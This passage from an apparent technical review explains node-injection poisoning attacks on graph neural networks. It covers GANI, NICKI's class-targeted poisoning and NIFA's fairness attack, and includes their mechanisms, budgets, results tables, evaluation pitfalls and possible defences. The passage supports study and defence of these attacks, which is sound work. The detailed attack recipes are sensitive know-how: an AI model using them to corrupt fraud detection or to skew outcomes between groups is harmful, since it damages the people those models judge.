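Links account for most of the damage. With random links, copying features from a class adds almost nothing to the drop in accuracy. With links from the genetic search, it adds 2.2 points on Cora but less than one on Citeseer and Cora-ML. On Pubmed, random features do slightly more damage than copied ones. Fang and colleagues suggest that some of the random nodes have more non-zero features than GANI normally allows.

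The GANI experiments did not test crossover, mutation or the tie-break separately. *GRAPHTEXTACK* gives some evidence on the first two from a related attack, which uses a genetic algorithm to choose each fake node's class as well as its links. On WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, that attack lowered accuracy to 71.7% with 1% fake nodes. Accuracy was 73.5% without crossover and 73.4% without mutation. *GRAPHTEXTACK* ranks candidates by how much they change an existing model's predictions and by the fake node's importance in the network, so the benefit of crossover and mutation could differ in GANI.

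### Two retests

Zhu and colleagues reran GANI at 5% and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their GCN's accuracy on Cora fell from 83.9% to 77.5%, close to the original result. They also tested the same attack as evasion, with the victim model's weights fixed. Accuracy under evasion was 77.8% on Cora and 79.8% on Cora-ML, compared with 77.5% and 80.2% under poisoning.

Retraining on the fake nodes therefore made almost no difference, which suggests that most of GANI's damage comes from contaminated averages. This is consistent with GANI's search, which uses a fixed surrogate and so measures only contamination.

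Zhu and colleagues also found a more effective way to place fake nodes that doesn't use a genetic algorithm. GANI gives each fake node a random class, even though its neighbours may be easier to push towards a different class. The newer method uses the surrogate to find the second most likely class for each real node. It links each fake node to several real nodes that share the same second most likely class, then gives the fake node features that favour that class. It draws degrees and sets feature values the same way GANI does. With 5% fake nodes, this method lowered the retrained GCN's accuracy to 76.5% on Cora and 76.4% on Cora-ML, compared with 77.5% and 80.2% for GANI.

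GANI also did less well in *GRAPHTEXTACK*'s tests on a model that uses a language model to turn each paper's text into features. With 5% fake nodes on Cora, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 66.1% under GANI, but to 63.9% under an adapted AFGSM and 62.6% under an adapted Nettack. Both also beat GANI at 1% and 3%. This may be because nearly all the features from a language model are non-zero. GANI then can't pick out common words, so it gives each fake node the average features of its class.

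### The cost of the search

Each score requires a prediction from the surrogate but no training. For one fake paper on Cora, GANI makes about 2,130 predictions to shorten the list of neighbours and 4,000 in the genetic search. All 124 fakes require about 760,000 predictions. On Cora-ML at 1%, the total is about 180,000 predictions, while NIPA needs 1.6 million training runs under the settings in DeepRobust's example script.

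The amount of computation rises quickly with the size of the graph. At a fixed injection rate, a larger graph means more fake nodes, more possible neighbours for each and more work per prediction. If the attacker recomputes the whole graph every time, doubling its size means the single-link tests take about eight times as much computation. Updating only the nodes within two links of the fake node would save much of this work. A 5% attack on Pubmed needs about 17 million predictions, nearly four fifths of them for single-link tests.

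Fang and colleagues ran the search on parallel processors but did not report running times. An attacker with more computing power may be able to make the attack stronger. In Akhondzadeh and colleagues' tests, larger populations and more rounds strengthened the genetic attack, while the leading gradient attack gained little from extra computation.

### Do the fake nodes look real?

Fang and colleagues plotted the degree distributions of the clean and poisoned graphs and found them similar at injection rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The poisoned graphs have fewer low-degree nodes because GANI tends to link its fake nodes to such nodes, which raises their degrees. The plots support the claim that drawing degrees from real nodes avoids an obvious spike in the distribution, but they do not show how large a difference would make a defender suspicious.

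To compare features, the researchers used t-SNE, which plots long lists of numbers as points on a flat plot and tries to keep similar ones close together. The fake papers' points fell among those of the real papers, but GANI gives identical features to all the fakes of one class, so the plot for Cora has only seven fake points. At 5%, each stands for about 18 papers, and on Pubmed each stands for more than 300. The plot can show that a single fake has plausible features, but it doesn't show how many copies there are. Fang and colleagues mention that an attacker could add randomness to the features.

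A fake node's degree and features can also look normal separately but unusual together. GANI links every fake node to papers outside its assigned class, which is unusual in a graph with high homophily. *JANUS* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) criticizes injection attacks more broadly, arguing that many rely on indirect measures of stealth or imitate only the local structure of a graph.

### Using fewer fake nodes

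Yan and colleagues' structure-aware node injection attack (SNIA) also aims to lower accuracy across a graph, but with a much smaller budget. It uses the graph's structure to choose candidates for attack and a homophily constraint to control the fake nodes' features. Yan and colleagues report that SNIA is significantly more efficient than earlier attacks against both ordinary and defended GNNs.

SNIA generates fake nodes without a surrogate model. This saves computation and avoids tailoring the attack to the wrong model, but it means the attacker cannot rank links by counting errors, as GANI does. The attacker has to rely on signs of weakness in the graph, such as a node's low degree.

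The homophily constraint may also limit the damage each link does. A fake node that resembles its neighbours is less conspicuous, but it shifts their averages less than a node with the features of another class would. With a very small budget, SNIA would have to compensate by choosing the fake nodes' neighbours well.

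## Can fake nodes harm one class or group selectively?

Fake nodes can seriously harm one class or social group while barely changing a model's overall accuracy. Overall accuracy averages over all nodes, so a group counts in proportion to its size. If a group makes up 5% of the nodes and its accuracy falls by 40 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 × 40 = 2 points. An operator could mistake that for ordinary variation between training runs. If accuracy on the other 95% of nodes rose by about 2.1 points, overall accuracy would not fall.

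### Pushing one class into another

NICKI is a poisoning attack that makes a model misclassify members of one class, the target class, as members of another, the base class. Sharma, Kukreja and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning*. In one of their examples, the target class is fraudulent users and the base class is legitimate ones. The attacker tries to maximise

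$$\sum_{v \in V_t} \mathbb{1}\left[f_{\theta^*}(G', v) = b\right],$$

which is the number of target-class nodes $V_t$ that the model assigns to the base class $b$ after training on the poisoned graph $G'$. AFGSM designs separate fakes for each target, but NICKI uses one set against the whole class.

The attack repeats four steps:

1. A GCN turns each fake node into a vector. For this step only, every fake node is linked to all other nodes and has every feature, so that information from the whole graph can reach it.
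2. A small neural network scores each possible feature from this vector, and NICKI keeps the highest-scoring features that the budget allows.
3. A second network scores each possible link from the features of the two nodes, and NICKI again keeps the best.
4. NICKI trains a surrogate GCN on the resulting graph, measures the attack's loss and updates the networks by gradient descent.

Because links are discrete, NICKI uses a smooth approximation to select the highest scores. It gives most of the weight to the highest score, lowers that score so that another becomes the highest, and repeats until it has selected enough scores.

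The loss in step 4 makes the surrogate's output for each fake node resemble its average output for the target class, but the fake nodes are labeled as the base class in training. A model that learns to classify them as the base class will therefore tend to misclassify real members of the target class the same way, because they are similar to the fakes.

Sharma and colleagues accept that the attacker cannot set the labels. They expect whoever labels the data to assign the fakes to the base class, and a second version of NICKI makes this mistake more likely. It first links each fake to popular base-class nodes and generates features typical of that class. It then adds the attack's own links, with a penalty for moving too far from those features.

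### How much damage does NICKI do?

Sharma and colleagues set the budget as a share of the target class. At $r = 0.03$, they add three fake nodes for every 100 nodes in that class, and each fake node can have the graph's average number of links. The reported accuracies on Cora are consistent with a target class of about 450 papers, 359 of them in the test set. If so, $r = 0.03$ would be about 13 fake nodes, or 0.5% of the whole graph, and $r = 0.15$ would be about 67, or 2.5%.

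The fakes are a much larger share of the relevant training labels. Only 10% of the real nodes are training nodes, so if the classes are split evenly, there are as many labelled fakes as labelled members of the target class at $r = 0.10$. At $r = 0.15$, the labelled fakes outnumber those members by three to two.

The experiments used Cora, Citeseer, PolBlogs (a network of 1,086 American political blogs with no node features) and a sample of 10,004 Reddit posts. The table shows a retrained GCN's percentage accuracy on the target class. The baselines are random injection, preferential attachment, NIPA and an adapted AFGSM.

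| Graph | Clean | Budget, $r$ | Strongest baseline | NICKI | NICKI with hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.9 | 0.03 | 76.3 | 67.4 | 74.1 |
| Cora | 81.9 | 0.15 | 74.4 | 39.8 | 72.1 |
| Citeseer | 74.0 | 0.03 | 74.2 | 66.3 | 71.3 |
| Citeseer | 74.0 | 0.15 | 73.2 | 45.3 | 73.2 |
| PolBlogs | 93.2 | 0.03 | 90.6 | 81.6 | 91.1 |
| PolBlogs | 93.2 | 0.15 | 89.1 | 65.2 | 85.3 |
| Reddit | 93.5 | 0.03 | 88.2 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
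| Reddit | 93.5 | 0.15 | 85.4 | 78.0 | 86.3 |

Without hiding, NICKI beats every baseline except AFGSM on Reddit at the smallest budget. The largest loss is 42 points on Cora, where most of the target papers moved to the base class, as the attacker intended.

Hiding the fake nodes removes most of this advantage. On Citeseer at the largest budget, the hidden version does no more damage than random injection, and on Reddit AFGSM does more damage than the hidden version at every budget. The version without hiding causes the largest losses, but its results assume that the fake nodes are labelled as the base class, even though it does nothing to make them look like that class. This assumption is less plausible than it is for the hidden version.

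The baselines are also weaker than they could be, because the NIPA results come from DeepRobust's unreliable implementation and AFGSM is designed to attack a single target.

The loss also depends heavily on which classes are chosen. In tests on Cora at $r = 0.07$ without hiding, four pairs of classes lost 31, 14, 12 and 2 points. The pair that lost 31 points has the same scores as the pair in the main experiments, so the main results on Cora probably show an unusually vulnerable class.

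Sharma and colleagues report accuracy only for the target class, so it is unclear how selective the attack is. The target class makes up about a sixth of Cora's test papers, so if the attack affected no other class, the 42-point loss would lower overall accuracy by about 7 points. At $r = 0.03$, overall accuracy would drop by 2.4 points.

### How to measure harm to a group

A group can also be defined by a sensitive attribute, such as gender or region, that has nothing to do with the class the model predicts. Researchers usually measure unfairness between two such groups with statistical parity and equal opportunity. For a yes-or-no prediction, the gaps are

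$$\Delta_{SP} = \left|P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid s = 0) - P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid s = 1)\right|,$$

$$\Delta_{EO} = \left|P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid y = 1, s = 0) - P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid y = 1, s = 1)\right|.$$

Here $s$ is the person's group, $y$ is the true label and $\hat{y}$ is the prediction. $\Delta_{SP}$ is the gap between groups in how often they get a positive prediction, and $\Delta_{EO}$ is the same gap among only the people whose true label is positive. Smaller gaps mean fairer predictions.

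Suppose a model approves loans for two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in each group would repay.

| | Group A, before | Group B, before | Group A, after | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved among the 50 who would repay | 40 | 40 | 48 | 32 |
| Approved among the 50 who would not | 10 | 10 | 18 | 2 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% | 66% | 34% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

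Before the attack, both gaps are zero. Afterwards,

$$\Delta_{SP} = |0.66 - 0.34| = 0.32, \qquad \Delta_{EO} = \left|\frac{48}{50} - \frac{32}{50}\right| = 0.32.$$

The model now approves almost twice as many people from group A, but its accuracy is still 80%, both overall and within each group. Group A gets more wrongful approvals and group B gets more wrongful refusals, and both count as errors when accuracy is measured.

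An operator also has to check accuracy, because the gaps alone can mislead. *FairGSE* (2025) points out that a model that gives everyone a positive prediction has gaps of zero, however many of those predictions are wrong.

Papers also differ in how they extend $\Delta_{SP}$ to more than two classes. *Let's Grow an Unbiased Community* (2025) adds up the gaps for all classes and halves the total, while the paper that introduced NIFA takes an average. The results are the same for two classes, but with four classes the first method gives twice the value of a simple average.

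### How NIFA widens the gap

*Are Your Models Still Fair?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Node Injection-based Fairness Attack (NIFA), a poisoning attack that widens these gaps while trying to preserve accuracy. Earlier fairness attacks changed links between existing nodes. For example, *Adversarial Inter-Group Link Injection Degrades the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (Hussain, Cao and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can disadvantage a particular subgroup by adding links between groups.

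NIFA follows two principles when it places its fake nodes. The first, uncertainty maximisation, is to link them to real nodes whose predictions are easy to change. To find these nodes, NIFA trains a GCN and runs it 20 times, switching off a random part of the model each time. If a node's predictions vary a lot, the model is uncertain about it. NIFA targets the most uncertain half of each group.

The second principle is to increase homophily within each sensitive group. NIFA divides the fakes equally between the two groups and links each one only to targets in its assigned group. If a real node has $n_s$ neighbours from its own group out of $n$ in total, adding $m$ fakes changes its homophily from

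$$\frac{n_s}{n} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{n_s + m}{n + m}.$$

For example, if six of a user's ten neighbours are in the same group as the user, adding two fake neighbours raises the same-group share from 60% to 67% (8 of 12), counting the fakes as members of that group. The fakes also connect users within the group, so a two-layer GCN can pass information between users who share a fake neighbour.

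NIFA then designs the fakes' features by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{CF} + \beta\left(\mathcal{L}_{SP} + \mathcal{L}_{EO}\right).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the usual classification loss on the real training nodes, which keeps the model accurate. $\mathcal{L}_{SP}$ is the negative squared difference between the two groups' average outputs, so minimising it pushes those outputs apart. $\mathcal{L}_{EO}$ does the same among nodes that share a true label. $\mathcal{L}_{CF}$ makes the features of fake nodes linked to one group differ from those of fake nodes linked to the other. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance these terms.

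The attacker alternates between training a surrogate GCN on the poisoned graph and updating the fake nodes' features, which must stay within the range of the real nodes' features. The surrogate therefore adapts to the fake nodes, unlike in AFGSM and GANI. The fake nodes have no labels during training.

An attacker using NIFA can't choose which group is harmed. The squared difference between the two groups' outputs is the same whichever is higher, so training will probably widen whatever gap already exists.

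### What does a 1% budget mean here?

Luo and colleagues tested NIFA on two samples of Pokec, a Slovak social network, and on DBLP, a network that links researchers who have written papers together. The models predict a user's field of work on Pokec and an author's research area on DBLP. The sensitive attribute is region on Pokec and gender on DBLP.

Their 1% rate is a share of the labelled nodes. Measured against all nodes, the injection rate is only about 0.15%.

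| Graph | Nodes | Labelled nodes | Fakes | Fakes as a share of all nodes | Links per fake | Average links per real node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 67,796 | 10,262 | 102 | 0.15% | 50 | 18 |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 | 8,797 | 87 | 0.13% | 50 | 16 |
| DBLP | 20,111 | 3,196 | 32 | 0.16% | 24 | 6 |

The last column is calculated from the number of nodes and links. Luo and colleagues state that each fake node has the graph's average degree, but the averages calculated from their totals are much lower than the fake nodes' degree. The fake nodes have about three to four times as many links as a typical real node, which could make them easier to spot.

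These links may also explain how so few fakes have such a large effect. On Pokec-z, 102 fakes with 50 links each have 5,100 links in total. If NIFA draws its targets from the labelled users, as a simplified version in the paper does, there are about 5,130 targets, so almost every target could have a fake neighbour.

### Large gaps, small losses in accuracy

Each cell in the table gives the value before and after the attack, averaged over five runs. Accuracy is in per cent and the gaps are in percentage points. FairGNN, FairVGNN and FairSIN are models designed to reduce unfairness.

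| Graph | Model | Accuracy | $\Delta_{SP}$ | $\Delta_{EO}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | GCN | 71.2 → 70.5 | 7.1 → 17.4 | 5.1 → 15.6 |
| Pokec-z | FairGNN | 68.8 → 69.4 | 1.9 → 5.7 | 1.5 → 4.2 |
| Pokec-z | FairVGNN | 68.6 → 67.7 | 3.8 → 11.0 | 2.6 → 9.3 |
| Pokec-z | FairSIN | 67.3 → 66.6 | 1.7 → 9.5 | 2.6 → 10.4 |
| Pokec-n | GCN | 70.9 → 70.1 | 0.9 → 10.1 | 2.4 → 9.9 |
| Pokec-n | FairGNN | 69.4 → 70.0 | 1.4 → 6.1 | 2.3 → 6.3 |
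| Pokec-n | FairVGNN | 67.8 → 65.7 | 1.9 → 3.5 | 3.1 → 3.7 |
| Pokec-n | FairSIN | 67.2 → 66.2 | 0.4 → 11.8 | 2.4 → 14.6 |
| DBLP | GCN | 95.9 → 93.4 | 3.8 → 13.5 | 1.9 → 20.3 |
| DBLP | FairGNN | 93.1 → 92.6 | 2.0 → 5.9 | 3.1 → 10.5 |
| DBLP | FairVGNN | 95.2 → 91.6 | 1.9 → 8.0 | 2.9 → 13.6 |
| DBLP | FairSIN | 94.7 → 92.5 | 0.2 → 10.9 | 0.5 → 23.7 |

On both Pokec graphs, the GCN's gaps grow by 7 to 10 points while its accuracy falls by less than one point. Accuracy falls further on DBLP, from 95.9% to 93.4%. This raises the error rate from 4.1% to 6.6%, which an operator might well notice.

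Fairness-aware training helps in some cases. FairGNN on Pokec-z has a smaller $\Delta_{SP}$ after the attack than an ordinary GCN has before it. FairSIN protects much less, and on Pokec-n it ends up less fair than the poisoned GCN. Some of the smaller changes could be noise. FairVGNN's $\Delta_{SP}$ on Pokec-n rises by 1.6 points, about the size of its standard deviation after the attack. GraphSAGE, a GNN without fairness training, is also hard to attack on Pokec-z, where its $\Delta_{EO}$ rises by only 0.7 points.

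Attacks designed to lower accuracy can also reduce measured unfairness. With the same number of fake nodes on Pokec-z, TDGIA lowered a GCN's accuracy to 62.2% and its $\Delta_{SP}$ from 7.1 to 1.7 points. An operator who checked only for unfairness could therefore mistake the poisoned model for an improved one.

The evidence for NIFA's first principle is mixed. Linking the fake nodes to the nodes with the fewest links, instead of the most uncertain ones, gave a larger $\Delta_{SP}$ on Pokec-n (12.4 points against 10.1). The $\Delta_{SP}$ was slightly smaller on Pokec-z and much smaller on DBLP (6.3 points against 13.5).

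### Replication and defences

In *Reassessing Fairness*, Figge, Gunneweg and colleagues (2025) independently reproduced NIFA's main result, that the attack consistently makes ordinary GNNs less fair without much loss of accuracy. They could only partly confirm that it beats other attacks, because they had trouble reproducing the baselines. NIFA still worked when they extended it to sensitive attributes with more than two values, but its effect was less stable on graphs with mixed or very high homophily.

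Defences can restore accuracy without reducing the unfairness. Luo and colleagues tried GNNGuard, a general filter that reduces the influence of links between dissimilar nodes. On Pokec-z, it brought accuracy back to 71.5%, slightly above the clean GCN's, but $\Delta_{SP}$ was 18.1 points, no better than without a defence. On DBLP, however, it lowered $\Delta_{SP}$ from 13.5 to 7.4 points.

They also tried leaving the most uncertain nodes out of the training loss. This reduced the gaps on Pokec-z with little change in accuracy, but the model remained clearly less fair than before the attack. They suggest, but did not test, strengthening the flow of information between groups to counteract the links that NIFA adds within them.

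Attackers can use similar methods on data that isn't a graph. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes a poisoning attack that generates many candidate datasets and looks for one that makes a classifier less fair with little effect on accuracy. The attack needs no gradients, so it can target types of models that gradient attacks cannot handle.

### What the attacker must know and the operator must measure

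Both attackers need to see the graph and its class labels, but only NIFA's attacker also needs to know everyone's sensitive attribute. That may be easy if profiles show it, as Pokec's do for gender, but much harder if users keep it private. Luo and colleagues name this requirement as a limitation. NICKI's attacker instead needs the fake nodes to receive a particular label.

| | NICKI | NIFA |
|---|---|---|
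| Intended harm | Members of one class are put in another | The model treats two groups differently |
| Knowledge needed | Graph, features and class labels | The same, plus a sensitive attribute for every node |
| Labels of fakes in training | Base class | None |
| What would reveal the harm | Accuracy for each class, and where the errors go | $\Delta_{SP}$ and $\Delta_{EO}$ for the attacked attribute |

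To notice NICKI, an operator has to measure accuracy separately for each class on real nodes with reliable labels. In the fraud example, that means checking what share of known fraudsters the model still catches. True labels may take months to arrive if fraud comes to light slowly. A sudden fall in the number of users classified as fraudulent would be an earlier warning, although it could also result from a real decline in fraud.

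To detect NIFA, the operator needs the same sensitive attribute as the attacker. The operator can then calculate $\Delta_{SP}$ from the predictions alone, while $\Delta_{EO}$ also requires true labels. Luo and colleagues recommend comparing these gaps between versions of a model. On Pokec-z, the attack raised the GCN's $\Delta_{SP}$ by about 10 points, and the standard deviation between clean runs was only 1.2, so the change would be easy to see. Graph statistics would be much less useful, because at the 1% rate none of the six that Luo and colleagues measured changed by more than 2%.

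Knowing which groups to check is harder. An operator who monitors Pokec for differences by gender could miss an attack that divides users by region. The group may not even be demographic. *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) finds that current defences improve accuracy across the graph but still predict poorly for nodes with few links.

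## How are the attacks tested, and what do the scores show?

Researchers usually test a poisoning attack by measuring how much accuracy a model loses when it trains on a graph that contains the fake nodes. The loss depends on the attack and its budget, but also on the dataset, the victim model and which nodes are scored, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. Most scores also don't distinguish damage caused by contaminated averages from damage caused by shifted weights.

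A typical test has six steps:

1. Split the original nodes into training, validation and test nodes.
2. Train the victim model on the clean graph and record its accuracy on the test nodes.
3. Design the fake nodes within the budget, usually with a surrogate model.
4. Add the fake nodes to the graph and retrain the victim from new random weights.
5. Measure accuracy again on the original test nodes, leaving the fake nodes out of the score.
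6. Repeat with other splits and random seeds, and average the results.

Ngo and colleagues use five splits, which differ in which nodes have labels, and do three runs on each with different seeds, which change the model's starting weights. Before each attack, they also tune the victim model's settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate, on clean data. Many studies instead attack a model with fixed settings. On Cora and Citeseer, the tuned models were generally easier to attack. For one combination of attack and model, tuning changed the share of misclassified targets by about 15 percentage points on average.

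### The datasets

Five datasets account for most of the published results.

| Dataset | Nodes | Links | Features | Classes | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 papers (2,485 in the largest connected part) | 5,429 (5,069) | 1,433, binary | 7 | Global and targeted poisoning |
| Cora-ML | 2,810 papers | 7,981 | 2,879, continuous | 7 | Global poisoning |
| Citeseer | About 2,110 papers in the largest connected part | About 3,700 | 3,703, binary | 6 | Nearly every type of attack |
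| PubMed | 19,717 papers | 44,324 | 500, continuous | 3 | Poisoning with more training labels |
| Reddit | 232,965 posts | 11.6 million | 602, continuous | 41 | Large-scale and single-node attacks |

Papers report different statistics for Citeseer. Sun and colleagues list 2,110 nodes and 3,757 links, while Fang and colleagues list 2,100 nodes and 3,668 links. Tao and colleagues also list 2,110 nodes, but their average degree is 4.5 instead of the 3.6 that Sun and colleagues' totals imply, perhaps because they counted a link from each node to itself. Ngo and colleagues give 3,327 nodes, the size of the full graph, but the same 3,668 links that Fang and colleagues report for its largest connected part. The ten-node difference doesn't change a 1% budget, which allows 21 fake nodes either way, but the full graph would allow 33.

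The graphs called "Reddit" differ much more. Zou and colleagues used all 232,965 posts, which average about 100 links each. Tao and colleagues drew a random sample of posts and kept its largest connected part, which has 10,004 posts averaging 3.7 links each. Sampling nodes removes most of the links, and nodes with few links are easier to attack. When a GCN averages over a post's neighbors, a fake node with a single link gets a weight of about 0.29 if the post already had four links, but only 0.07 if it had 100. An attack that works on almost every post in the sample could therefore fail on many posts in the full graph.

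### Why can't headline scores be ranked?

The headline scores of the best-known attacks measure different things.

| Attack | Headline score | Share of original nodes used for training | Does the victim retrain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPA | Accuracy on all test nodes | 10% | Yes |
| AFGSM | Accuracy on 50 chosen targets | 10% | Yes |
| GANI | Accuracy on all test nodes | 10% | Yes |
| G-NIA | Share of targets misclassified, with a separate fake node for each target or group | 64% | No |
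| TDGIA | Accuracy on all test nodes, averaged over several defended models | 54% to 88% | No |

AFGSM's score on Citeseer (22.4%) isn't directly comparable with GANI's (70.3%), even though a lower score means more damage. AFGSM injects ten fake nodes for each of its 50 targets, while GANI injects about 105 across the whole graph.

Comparing two scores of the same kind can also mislead. On Citeseer, NIPA leaves a GCN with 70.1% accuracy at an injection rate of 1%, and GANI leaves one with 70.3% at 5%. The clean models' accuracies were 77.3% in NIPA's test and 72.9% in GANI's, so the losses are 7.2 and 2.6 points. Even the losses don't show which attack places links better, because the two attacks work under different limits.

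Fang and colleagues had no official NIPA code, so they could not test it directly. Tao and colleagues wrote their own version, converted the fake nodes' features to binary values like those of real papers, and tested it against fixed models. On Citeseer, the GCN misclassified 23.0% of the targets, compared with 22.0% without an attack and 24.1% with a random fake node. When they ran their code in NIPA's original poisoning setting without the conversion, they reproduced its published performance. They concluded that NIPA's published results depend on continuous features.

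The explanation is plausible, but the test with binary features also kept the model's weights fixed, so the labels NIPA chooses had no effect. The weak result could come from the features, the fixed weights or both.

Adapting an attack to a new task can change it just as much. Fang and colleagues gave the targeted attacks random targets. They also replaced TDGIA's optimised features with features copied from random real nodes, so their test measures only how well TDGIA chooses links. However, their versions of Nettack and Metattack had twice GANI's edge budget, because each fake node already had a set of links before the attack began. GANI's half-point lead over Nettack on Citeseer is therefore more impressive than it looks, but its lead over TDGIA is little evidence of how well the original attack performs.

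The limit on a fake node's features also affects how often the attack succeeds. Tao and colleagues attacked each Citeseer paper with a single optimised fake node that had one link. The GCN misclassified 95.0% of the papers when the fake node could have as many non-zero features as the real paper with the most, and 87.0% when it could have only the average number.

The choice of victim model can matter more than any of these. In the KDD-CUP 2020 competition, most of the top attacks could lower an ordinary GCN's accuracy from 68.4% to less than 35%. Zou and colleagues report that the same attacks rarely lowered the weighted average accuracy of the 12 best-defended models by more than 4 points from 68.6%. This average gives more weight to the models that keep the highest accuracy under attack, so an attack that works only on weak models scores poorly.

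### How much of the loss comes from corrupted training?

In the transductive setting, a single accuracy score after retraining combines contaminated averages with shifted weights. Separating them takes four measurements:

| | Prediction on the clean graph | Prediction on the poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the clean graph | Normal accuracy, $a_{CC}$ | Contamination only, $a_{CP}$ |
| Training on the poisoned graph | Shifted weights only, $a_{PC}$ | Both effects, $a_{PP}$ |

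The loss from contamination alone is $a_{CC} - a_{CP}$, the loss from shifted weights alone is $a_{CC} - a_{PC}$, and the total loss is $a_{CC} - a_{PP}$. The first two losses need not add up to the total. Suppose contamination alone causes errors on eight nodes out of 100 and shifted weights alone on six, with four nodes in both groups. The total might be ten errors rather than 14. If retraining helps the model adjust to the fake nodes, $a_{PP}$ is higher than $a_{CP}$.

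Measuring $a_{PC}$ is easy for injected nodes. The researcher trains on the poisoned graph, deletes the fake nodes and their links, and predicts with the same weights. This works with a GCN because the size of its weight matrices depends on the number of features and classes, not on the number of nodes.

Zügner and Günnemann ran a four-way test of this kind with Metattack and found that shifted weights caused nearly all the damage. But their experiment changed links between existing nodes. For injected nodes, Zhu and colleagues' retest of GANI provides three of the four numbers. On Cora, contamination alone causes a loss of 6.1 points, and retraining increases that loss by only 0.3.

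The fourth number, $a_{PC}$, would still be useful. If it were close to $a_{CC}$, an owner who discovered GANI's fake nodes could delete them and keep using the trained model. If it were much lower, the owner would have to retrain. NIPA's published accuracies could be either $a_{PC}$ or $a_{PP}$, depending on whether the fake nodes were still in the graph at test time.

*Attack by Unlearning* comes close to measuring $a_{PC}$. Zhang and colleagues train a GCN on a graph with 5% fake nodes, each allowed five links, and then remove the fake nodes with three approximate unlearning methods. Unlearning also changes the weights, so the result reflects both the poisoned training and the unlearning. As a control, they apply unlearning to a model trained without fake nodes.

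Ngo and colleagues measure both $a_{CP}$ and $a_{PP}$ on a larger scale, for attacks that change links rather than inject nodes. With one change per target, Nettack made undefended models misclassify 27.8% of targets on average with fixed weights and 32.5% after retraining. The gap varied between graphs. For a GCN, retraining raised the rate from 29.6% to 33.5% on Cora, but only from 33.7% to 34.1% on PubMed.

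On ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, an attack called SGA caused the same average misclassification rate for a GCN with fixed weights as for one with retrained weights, at every budget from one to five changes per target. A few changes around one target probably have little effect on training when there are thousands of labelled nodes, but the result may not hold for a 5% global attack on a small graph.

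As with Nettack on Citeseer, some of the apparent effect of poisoning may come from ordinary variation between training runs. On Squirrel, a graph whose linked nodes often belong to different classes, the benchmark's simplest attack fooled a defended model on 2.1% of targets when the model's weights were fixed and on 11.3% after retraining. Nettack's rate rose from 0.3% to 6.5%. The published procedure does not include a control in which the model is retrained on the unchanged graph, so it is unclear how much of these increases the attacks caused.

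### Injection attacks designed for fixed models

Several of the strongest injection attacks are evasion attacks, so their published scores measure $a_{CP}$ and include no effect from retraining.

TDGIA first looks for nodes whose averages are easy to change. It scores a node $v$ by

$$\lambda_v = \frac{k_1}{\sqrt{\deg(v)\,d}} + \frac{k_2}{\deg(v)},$$

where $d$ is the maximum number of links per fake node and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants. The first term follows the GCN's weights, and the second suits models that take a plain average. If both constants are 1 and $d$ is 100, a node with two links scores 0.57 and a node with 50 links scores 0.03. TDGIA also favours nodes that the surrogate still classifies correctly. It then optimises the fake nodes' features by gradient descent, with a loss that falls to zero once the surrogate's confidence in the right class is low enough. This directs the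 effort towards nodes that the attack has not yet changed.

G-NIA trains a neural network to design fake nodes, so it doesn't have to solve a new optimisation problem for each target. The network generates a fake node's features from information about the target, its true class and its most likely wrong class. A second part then uses these features to choose the node's links. With one fake node and one link per target, Tao and colleagues made a GCN misclassify 99.9% of targets in their Reddit sample and 98.8% in a network of Amazon products. On Citeseer, where features are binary, the rate was 85.6%, one percentage point above AFGSM's.

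GA2C, the attack from *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks*, uses reinforcement learning and queries the victim model instead of using its gradients. TEANI, from Zhao and Zhang's *Highly Imperceptible Black-Box Graph Injection Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), takes a similar approach, with an agent that selects a fake node's features within a budget.

QUGIA, from *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*, links each fake node to a target and some of the target's neighbours. The fake starts as a copy of the target. QUGIA then changes a fixed number of its features to the lowest or highest value in the data, and uses the victim's responses to learn which changes help. The fake therefore still mostly resembles the nodes around it.

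QUGIA's evaluation compares eight attacks at injection rates of 1%, 3% and 5%, uses five seeds, and gives the rival reinforcement-learning attack the same number of queries. With 5% fake nodes on Cora, the average score over three undefended models was 81.5% under QUGIA and 89.9% under TDGIA.

The paper reports these scores as test accuracy, but they probably count only the nodes that each model classified correctly before the attack, so they should not be compared with GANI's 77.3%. On Cora, the score is 98.8% after TDGIA adds 1% fake nodes, while a GCN usually reaches about 84% without an attack.

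All these attacks describe a fake node with a list of numbers, but a real attacker writes a product description or a post. *Navigating the Black Box* addresses this problem with ATAG-LLM, an attack that uses a large language model to write the text of each fake node. One of its two test graphs has 41,551 history books sold on Amazon, with links between books that customers often buy or view together. ATAG-LLM prompts the language model for a title and description that fit the history genre but differ from the target's. It keeps the candidate text least similar to the target and its most influential neighbours, and links the fake node to some of these books. The resulting text is readable, but the test still uses a model that has finished training.

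Other researchers have tested two of the attacks in this group, TDGIA and G-NIA, after retraining. In Fang and colleagues' adapted versions with 5% fake nodes, TDGIA lowered a GCN's accuracy by about one point on all four citation networks, while G-NIA's effect ranged from a loss of 2.3 points on Cora to the small gain on PubMed. But in Luo and colleagues' fairness experiments on Pokec-z, TDGIA lowered a GCN's accuracy by nine points with far fewer fake nodes, so retraining doesn't always protect a model from an attack designed for fixed weights. The original papers on GA2C, TEANI, QUGIA and ATAG-LLM test them as evasion attacks, so those results don't show how they would perform as poisoning.

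### Larger graphs and shared benchmarks

Most poisoning results come from graphs with fewer than 20,000 nodes. TDGIA's tests are much larger, partly because the attack never has to retrain a victim. Zou and colleagues added 500 fake nodes to each of three graphs:

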